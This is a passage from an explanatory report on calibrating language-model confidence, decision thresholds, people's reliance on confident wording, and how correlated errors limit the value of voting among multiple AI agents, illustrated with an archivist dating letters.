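*Calibration Is Not Enough* also compares ten confidence signals from 11 language models on several sets of questions. Averaged over the models, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Yet stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones about equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA.

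As with a constant confidence, a score with low calibration error could still be poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A score based on the models' attention weights had the lowest errors, 0.02 and 0.05, but its AUROC was only 0.55 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that differences in difficulty alone can cause such a shift, so the archivist should label a sample of the letters the assistant will actually date.

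### Rewording the question

Rewording a prompt can change the model's confidence, its answer or both. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence barely changes when the instruction to answer is reworded, but the test varied only instructions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", not the question itself.

The signals did much worse when the answer changed. The researchers drew ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same. They defined sensitivity as how much more confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group. For stated confidence, it was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, so answers that contradicted each other got nearly the same confidence. The probability of "True" did better, at 0.18 and 0.25. A probe that read only the question scored 0.00 on both sets because it gives every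 answer to a question the same confidence.

Sensitivity ignores direction, so a model that was more confident in its wrong answers could score well. A simulated predictor that gave random confidences of 0 or 1 also scored 0.18, although it gave inconsistent figures to answers with the same meaning. But the idea leads to a check that needs no labels. The archivist can ask in one conversation how likely a letter is to date from the 1840s, and in another how likely the same letter is to date from the 1850s. If the assistant answers 90% both times, at least one figure is badly wrong.

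Small changes to a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests this with 544 simple prompts, such as one to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly in all four attempts, for 16 right answers in total.

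The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers correct and 92.4% of families passed. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families.

If Astra's errors were independent, it would pass about 70% of families, because 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. It passed far more, so its errors must cluster in a few families. With an overall error rate of 2.2% and a family failure rate of 7.6%, each failed family contained between four and five errors in 16 answers on average. If a model with this record reported 98% confidence in every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated overall but right only about 71% of the time in the families it failed. The exam doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether models are less confident on the families they fail.

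The exam's failure rates probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions. The exam also relies heavily on vision. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. That weakness would matter to an archivist whose assistant reads scanned letters.

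### What a mistake costs

Suppose a right date in the catalogue is worth 1, a wrong date costs *L*, and a blank entry is worth nothing. If a date has a probability *p* of being right, the expected value of entering it is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Entering a date has a positive expected value only if *p*, the probability that the date is right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the harm from a wrong date divided by the benefit from a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, the archivist should enter any date that is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%. For a disputed will, where the harm might be 99 times the benefit, it is 99%.

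The assistant gave 90% confidence to its dates for 60 of the 100 postmarked letters, and 45 of those dates were correct. With *L* = 4, an archivist who trusted the 90% figure would expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per letter, or 30 in all. The actual result would be 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 per letter, a total loss of 15. If the archivist had corrected the confidence to 75%, it would have been below the threshold, and leaving those entries blank would have avoided the loss.

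The English and German letters show why correcting the average isn't always enough. Their shared confidence of 80% is at the threshold, so entering all 200 dates would break even. But entering an English date would gain 0.75 on average, and entering a German one would lose 0.75. A score that distinguished the two languages could have the same ECE of zero and let the archivist gain 75 by entering only the English dates.

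ECE also counts calibration errors that don't affect the decision. If answers given at 60% confidence are right 45% of the time, the archivist leaves them blank either way, but an error of the same size at 90% confidence causes a loss.

Often the archivist can ask an expert instead of using the assistant's answer. If a historian always finds the right date and charges *k*, asking is worth 1 − *k*, and the archivist should accept the assistant's date only if *p* is greater than 1 − *k*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 4 and a fee of 0.5, the threshold rises from 80% to 90%, so a calibrated confidence of 85% would justify entering the date only when no historian is available.

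### Answering only above a threshold

Selective prediction means giving an answer only when confidence reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions answered, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. For the 100 letters, a threshold of 90% gives 60% coverage and 25% risk, and a threshold of 60% gives full coverage and 31% risk. The curve is nearly flat, so the assistant's confidence does little to screen out its errors.

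Risk treats every answer above the threshold alike, so an error at 99% confidence counts no more than one at 81%. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, propose confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA) to penalise confident errors more heavily. For a threshold *τ*, an answer with confidence *c* gets the weight

(*c* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*)

CWSA adds the weight of each right answer, subtracts the weight of each wrong one, and averages the result over all the answers given. A second version, CWSA+, doesn't subtract the weights of wrong answers.

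CWSA penalises individual confident errors, but because its gains and penalties are symmetric, it still rewards overconfidence in answers that are more likely right than wrong. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected contribution is its weight multiplied by 2*q* − 1, so raising the confidence raises the expected score whenever *q* is above one half. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant scores 0.256 on the 100 letters, and correcting its overconfident 90% to 75% lowers the score to 0.166.

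Shahnazari and colleagues' simulation shows the same problem. At a threshold of 50%, their "overconfident" model scores 0.797 and their "calibrated" model scores 0.731. The labels are also misleading, because the "overconfident" model has an ECE of about 0.007 and the "calibrated" one about 0.13. Their other tests used image classifiers, so there is no evidence yet that CWSA works well for language models. When the cost of a mistake is known, reporting the total gain or loss at the chosen threshold is simpler. With *L* = 4 and a threshold of 80%, the total is −15 for the assistant's stated confidence and 0 after the correction.

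### How people read confident wording

Many users see a phrase such as "likely" or "I'm sure" instead of a number, and may infer a different probability from the model's. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. An archivist who accepts only dates with at least a 70% chance of being right would therefore reject a "likely" date, even though the chatbot's estimate was above that threshold. Readers also interpret the same phrase differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a phrase by a range of perceived probabilities instead of a single one.

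A fixed dictionary of confidence phrases wouldn't solve this, because models don't use the phrases consistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) ranked each model's phrases by how often the answers containing them were right, and found that the ranking changed from one dataset to another.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often confidently worded answers were wrong and how often people relied on such wording. They had three models answer exam questions in five languages and express some certainty or doubt in their answers. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin, compared with 49% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

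In one study, bilingual participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time on average across languages, including 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Participants also gave less weight to expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English, so models' more frequent hedging in Japanese gave them less protection.

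Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, it is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Nobody measured this directly, because the two rates come from different questions and the participants never saw the answers. If 85% of the model's strongly worded answers are right, relying on one is still better than leaving the question unanswered, as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 5.6 times the benefit of a right one. For the small Llama model, that multiple is about 1.

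People who see a full explanation still struggle to spot errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read answers from older models and estimated the chance that each was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence, which was calculated from token probabilities the participants couldn't see. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

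Hedging changes how people respond to an answer. In a preregistered experiment with 404 people and medical questions, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found that doubt expressed in the first person lowered people's confidence in the system and their agreement with it. But hedging is useful only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. Participants' estimates were then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

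Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They usually followed the model, and when they didn't, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning helps people avoid an error only if they can find a better answer or decline to answer. Access to AI may make people less willing to decline. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could ask an AI were much less likely to withhold an answer, and AI advice nearly doubled their confidence.

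### Why a threshold still needs calibration

Calibration is still useful despite these failures, as the three assistants from the first example show. Each dated 12 of 20 letters correctly, but A gave every date 60% confidence, B gave its right dates 99% and its wrong ones 95%, and C gave half its dates 90% and the rest 30%. The table shows the results if a wrong date carries a penalty of 4 and the archivist enters every date with confidence above 80%.

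| Assistant | Dates entered | Right | Wrong | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, no discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: perfect discrimination, badly calibrated | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 |
| C: calibrated, good discrimination | 10 | 9 | 1 | +5 |

B has the best risk-coverage curve of the three because the curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A threshold of 97% would admit only B's 12 right dates and gain 12. This fits the argument of Shahnazari and colleagues that a poorly calibrated model can be useful if it declines to answer when it is uncertain. But the archivist needs labels to find that threshold.

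The rule *L*/(1 + *L*) gives a threshold before anyone has checked an answer, but it works only if confidence scores near that threshold are accurate for the letters being read. Discrimination determines how many useful answers remain above the threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* itself considers the usual calibration measures sufficient in controlled settings where the prompt is fixed and answers vary little. An archive that asks the same question of every letter may come close to these conditions, provided the archivist has also checked the groups that matter.

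## What agreement among models is worth when they share errors

The archivist knows the assistant's stated confidence and that three other agents examined the undated letter and gave the same decade as the assistant. How much their agreement adds depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose they answered separately, since agents that see each other's answers can copy each other's errors.

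### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets it out, assumes an odd number of voters who each choose one of two answers. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. For *M* voters, that chance is

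Σ C(*M*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*M* + 1)/2 to *M*

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *M*.

Suppose three agents each say whether a letter dates from before 1850, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of letters, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With nine such agents, the majority would be right on 98.0%.

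Agents are independent if, once the true answer is fixed, an error by one doesn't change the probability of an error by another. If the first agent gets a letter wrong, the second must still have only a 20% chance of getting it wrong. Accurate agents can be independent and yet agree often, because they agree whenever they are both right.

Under this condition, a unanimous answer is strong evidence. The three agents are all right on 51.2% of letters and all wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 51.2/52.0 = 98.5% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for *K* agents:

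1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*K*)

For a split vote, the winning margin replaces *K*, so 8 to 5 is as strong as 3 to 0. Sasahara and colleagues also show that independent agents should disagree often. With 20 agents that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two agents dissent in about 61% of cases. If the archivist's agents almost never disagree, either the letters are easy or the agents probably share errors.

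### Questions that fool every agent

Now suppose that all three agents get 15% of the letters wrong for the same reason, perhaps because the writers used old-fashioned paper. Each agent is still right 80% of the time overall, so it is right on 0.80/0.85 = 94.1% of the other letters, where the errors are independent. The agents are unanimously right on 0.85 × 0.941³ = 70.9% of all letters and unanimously wrong on 15.0%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 70.9/85.9 = 82.5% of the time, barely better than one agent's 80%.

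Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still scores 80%. The agents also look more dependable, since they now agree on 86% of letters instead of 52%. Adding more agents makes unanimity less reassuring.

| Agents | Majority right, independent errors | Unanimous answer right, independent errors | Majority right, 15% of letters fool all | Unanimous answer right, 15% of letters fool all |
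|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 98.5% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | over 99.99% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| 21 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 85.0% | 61.3% |

The majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, because it is always wrong on the misleading letters. Unanimous answers become less accurate because at least one of the 21 agents usually gets any given ordinary letter wrong, so the misleading letters make up a large share of the unanimous votes. This is a version of the paradox of unanimity.

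Real questions don't divide so neatly into ordinary and misleading ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a smoother model in which each agent's judgement combines a part common to all agents with a part of its own. If *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

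Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, even an infinite committee is wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit. It also shows that, when the agents are interchangeable and the two answers equally likely, no other way of combining the votes beats the majority.

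### The effective number of voters

Researchers often summarise shared errors as the *effective number of voters*, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a correlated group. They start from the correlation *r* between two agents' errors. If each agent has an error rate *e*,

*r* = (share of questions both get wrong − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*))

In the example with misleading letters, two agents are both wrong on 15.3% of letters, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. This gives *r* = (0.153 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.71.

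If one vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. The average of *N* votes that all correlate at *r* has variance (*v*/*N*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The three agents are therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.71) = 1.24 independent voters. Adding more agents can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is 1.4 here. The formula needs labels, because *r* depends on which answers are wrong. *r* also includes any correlation that arises because the agents find the same letters difficult, and the formula doesn't measure how accurate the voters are.

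*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of language models is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items.

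Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable readings. That doesn't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt hardly changed it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different developers didn't restore independence either. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

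Copies of a single model are usually worth even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed about the same with anywhere from 5 to 40 copies.

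The copies could see the market price before they bet, but that doesn't seem to explain the correlation. When Begin and colleagues ran copies of four models separately, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters would be worth 2.2 independent ones. The questions target common misconceptions, so both correlations may be higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

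Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to training on preferences between answers, the same kind of training that worsened calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral models. In the Tulu 3 models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Sampling more randomly lowers the correlation, but too much randomness also lowers accuracy. Similarly, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review, and found that taking the majority of three answers from one model was almost no better than taking one.

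### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Models can share errors in two ways: by failing on the same questions, which *r* measures, and by giving the same wrong answer when they fail. Two models that are both wrong always agree on a yes/no question, but they may disagree when there are more possible answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. On the first, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

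Models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because a good multiple-choice question contains a wrong option that tempts people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models shared more wrong answers, even after accounting for whether they had the same developer. The questions may partly explain this, since those that strong models still miss could have especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. Either way, an archivist who picks the four most accurate models shouldn't expect their remaining errors to differ much.

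Models' forecasting errors are also correlated, although the usual measure exaggerates how strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even though they shared no false belief.

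### A test with 125 votes per question

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes answers more accurate when nothing outside the models can check them. They asked each of five open-weight models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, every question 25 times, for 125 votes per question. They used 100 questions each on facts, common sense and events after the models' training, and 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

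They combined the votes by five rules:

- take the majority answer;
- take the answer given with the highest confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expected the answer to be;
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer.

None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer, and on future events they all performed about as well as a coin toss. Weighting by confidence didn't help because stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

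Voting among repeated answers strengthens whatever a model already tends to answer. If a model gets a yes/no question right in 60% of its attempts, the majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time, but if it gets the question right in only 40%, the majority is right about 15% of the time. Whether voting helps overall depends on the mix of questions. Voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on factual questions from 74.0% for single answers to 79.9%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 51.7% to 28.3%.

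With only 100 questions, the 95% interval around each accuracy extends roughly 8 to 10 points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. The results show that voting can't be relied on to help with these models, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it accounts for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so something in the strings must have led both models towards the same choice. Models can therefore agree without any shared knowledge of the subject, although the experiment doesn't measure how much this contributes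 to their errors on real questions.

The conference version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement could still serve as a warning that a question needs checking. In Kohli's data, disagreement was the more useful warning, since the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items but only 63.1% of the others. An archivist with limited time should therefore first check the letters on which the agents disagree, without treating the rest as settled.

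### The "surprisingly popular" rule

The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, is meant to find the right answer when most voters are wrong. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how the others will vote. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

In the standard example, people vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose 80% vote yes and expect 95% of voters to agree. The other 20% know the answer and know that most people get it wrong, so they expect 80% to vote yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% vote yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule picks it.

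The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and expect others to miss it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of such a minority among language models. The models predicted each other's votes much better than they predicted whether an answer was right, but their vote predictions didn't reveal which models were better informed. If every agent learned the same false date for a style of letterhead, none would vote for the true date or predict that the others would miss it.

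On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule was right only about 20%. This is weak evidence that the rule does worse than chance in general, because there were only 35 questions and the exam's organisers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, which pushes the accuracy of any rule based on models' votes below 50%. On the other sets of questions, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer did about as well as chance.

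### The best member and the average member

Whether voting appears to work also depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

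That is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The 15 models' average score was 0.746, so the vote beat a randomly picked model by almost ten points on average, and only four models beat the vote. Kohli's panel had a smaller gain over its average judge, scoring 72.0% compared with 67.5%, while the best judge scored 71.8%. On Kohli's two other sets of sentence questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. An archivist without labels can't be sure which agent is best, so voting can still be a reasonable choice.

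Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but can't identify it. The figure doesn't support this, because if fifteen models guessed at random among the four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

When the members are strong and similar, even the best panel may add almost nothing. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-model juries from its five best judges, and the top jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

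### Where agreement works well

Agreement looks much more useful in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). A Qwen model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and several methods each chose one. In the consensus method, Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi models each solved the problem once, and the method used their most common answer to choose a solution. Liu compared this with models trained to check solutions, including process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct solution.

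| How the solution was chosen | MATH-500 (500 maths problems) | AIME 2024 (30 harder maths problems) | GPQA (198 graduate science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Larger Qwen process reward model | 94.6 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| AceMath, which scores whole solutions | 95.6 | 56.7 | 30.3 |
| Consensus of four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

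Consensus was best or tied for best on every set, and it needed no labelled training data. On MATH-500, its lead over the step-checking models was statistically significant, but its lead over AceMath could be due to chance, as could its lead over the larger Qwen checker on GPQA. Its 20-point gain over choosing the most common answer on AIME amounts to six problems.

Some of the gain may also come from consulting stronger models than the one that wrote the solutions. Liu tested this by comparing panels of different models with repeated answers from one model of similar accuracy. The panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better, though again on only 30 problems.

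Unanimity was very strong evidence of correctness in mathematics. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time. Liu's figures imply that this was 20 out of 26 questions, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 89%. Even the low end of that range is well above the panel's overall accuracy of 37%.

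### Why wrong answers need room to differ

In Liu's study, errors by models from different families had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.39 among Kohli's judges, so Liu's models didn't fail more independently. The studies differed in the kind of answer required. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that all fail on it may still disagree. The effective number of voters doesn't capture this, because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

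Liu calculates how often all *M* models give the same wrong answer. In the simplest case, where each question has one especially tempting wrong answer,

share unanimously wrong = (share of questions all *M* get wrong) × *s*^*M*

where *s* is the chance that a model that fails gives the tempting answer. Suppose all four agents fail on 10% of the archive's letters. If the archivist asks whether each letter dates from before 1850, *s* is 1 and the agents are unanimously wrong on 10%. If the archivist asks for the year and *s* is one half, they are unanimously wrong on 0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.6%. Agreement on a specific year is therefore much better evidence than agreement on a yes/no answer.

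Models can make the same error even when many answers are possible. The four models were unanimously wrong on 0.4% of MATH-500 and 3.0% of GPQA, but on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Liu found that many of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Even in mathematics, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

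The value of agreement therefore depends as much on the source of the errors as on the form of the answer. If the agents' errors come from misreading faded handwriting, each may read a different year, so agreement on one year is good evidence that it is correct. But if they learned a wrong date from the same reference book, they will agree on it however the archivist words the question.

Different inputs can help even when every vote comes from one model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three prompts with different examples to classify speakers at city council meetings. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single prompt, and 24% to 30% of each prompt's errors were ones the other two didn't make. The archivist could similarly have one agent work from the handwriting, another from the people mentioned and a third from the physical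 paper.

Voting also works best when the members are about equally good. Liu notes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker. This fits the result on Colombian law, where the models' scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905.

### Choosing weights and thresholds with labels

Using labels from earlier questions to weight models can improve on a plain vote or average, though the gains vary. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 94 forecasting questions that resolved after the models were trained. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Weights fitted to 160 older questions lowered the score to 0.241, better than any single model but only slightly better than always answering 50%. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from those of the other models,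 not to the most accurate ones. On Kohli's panels, by contrast, weighting judges by their accuracy gained almost nothing over a plain vote.

Labels can also show how many agents should have to agree. Like a confidence threshold, this number should depend on how serious a mistake is. Li and Hai used half of their labelled items to estimate each model's error rates and correlations and choose the number of votes required, then measured the average penalty for mistakes on the other half. On their scale, the penalty was 60.25 for a simple majority and 52.50 for a threshold that accounted for the seriousness of mistakes but assumed independent errors. Including the correlations lowered it only slightly further, to 50.77, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from matching the threshold to the seriousness of mistakes.

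## Confidence weighting and discussion among agents

A confident, wrong agent can mislead a group in two ways. If the group weights votes by stated confidence, an agent that reports 99% has more influence than one that reports 60%. If the agents read each other's answers before they vote, some may give up a right answer and adopt the wrong one. Correcting the weights helps only with the first problem, because after a discussion every agent may vote for the wrong answer.

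### How the counting rule decides the result

Suppose two agents correctly say that a letter dates from before 1850, each with 60% confidence, and a third says it dates from 1850 or later, with 99% confidence. The table shows the result under four rules, first with the stated confidences and then with the third agent's confidence corrected to 60%.

| Rule | Before 1850 (right) | 1850 or later (wrong) | Group's answer | After the correction |
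|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 2 | 1 | Right | Right, 2 to 1 |
| Add the stated confidences | 1.20 | 0.99 | Right | Right, 1.20 to 0.60 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 | Wrong | Right, 0.53 to 0.47 |
| Add the log-odds | 0.81 | 4.60 | Wrong | Right, 0.81 to 0.41 |

Averaging also counts the probability each agent assigns to the other answer, so an agent that is 60% confident in "before 1850" adds 40% to "1850 or later". The log-odds of a confidence *c* is ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is 0.41 for 60% and 4.60 for 99%.

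Adding log-odds is the right rule if every confidence is calibrated, the agents err independently and the two answers were equally likely at the start. The two agents at 60% then give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for the earlier date, and the third gives 99 to 1 against it, so the later date has a 98% chance of being right. A calibrated 99% should outweigh the other two votes, but the rule fails here because the third agent's 99% is inflated. If the dates it gives at 99% confidence are right only 60% of the time, its log-odds should be 0.41, and the group then picks the earlier date with 60% confidence.

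When two agents agree on an answer at 60% confidence each, the log-odds rule lets a third agent outvote them if its confidence is above 69%. An agent that reports 100% has infinite log-odds and decides the vote alone, which is a serious problem when some models report 100% on most questions. Adding the stated confidences instead limits that agent's influence, because one agent can never outvote two at 60%. But it also prevents a well-calibrated expert from overruling two guessers.

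### Correcting each agent's confidence as results come in

Weighting by confidence gave no consistent gain in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests, and in some groups of models the more confident ones are less likely to be right. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, had 18 models write programs for BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks, and tested whether the programs worked. When only one of two models solved a task, it was the more confident one 42% of the time, counting ties as half.

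MARGIN corrects each agent's confidence using its past results. It keeps running averages of the agent's accuracy and stated confidence, separately for low, middle and high confidence. After each result, the new accuracy estimate is 0.96 times the old one plus 0.04 times the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so roughly the last 25 results count most. MARGIN then multiplies the agent's stated confidence by a correction factor, which is its average accuracy divided by its average confidence. An agent that averages 90% confidence and 60% accuracy gets a factor of 0.67, so its next answer given with 90% confidence is counted at 60%. If an agent has few results in a confidence range, MARGIN also uses results from its other ranges. Finally, it adds up the corrected confidences for each answer.

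On BigCodeBench, this raised the share of tasks where the group chose a working program from 13.9% to 27.9%. On an easier set of tasks, the share rose less, from 87.9% to 92.3%, and on a third set it was unclear whether there was a gain. Part of the BigCodeBench result depends on how the coordinator breaks ties, because the uncorrected confidences left the top answer tied on 78.5% of tasks. With ties broken at random, the gain was still about 13 points.

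Armstrong proves that the accuracy estimate is biased if an agent's score falls faster after an error than it rises after a success. If errors count twice as heavily as successes, the estimate for an agent that is right 80% of the time settles at an average of 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 67%.

MARGIN also needs feedback on whether each agent was right, including those whose answers the group rejected. When Armstrong gave feedback only on the agent with the highest corrected confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 points. Tests can easily check 18 programs, but an archivist who later finds a postmark has to compare it with every agent's date, not just the one in the catalogue.

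### Letting weak agents abstain

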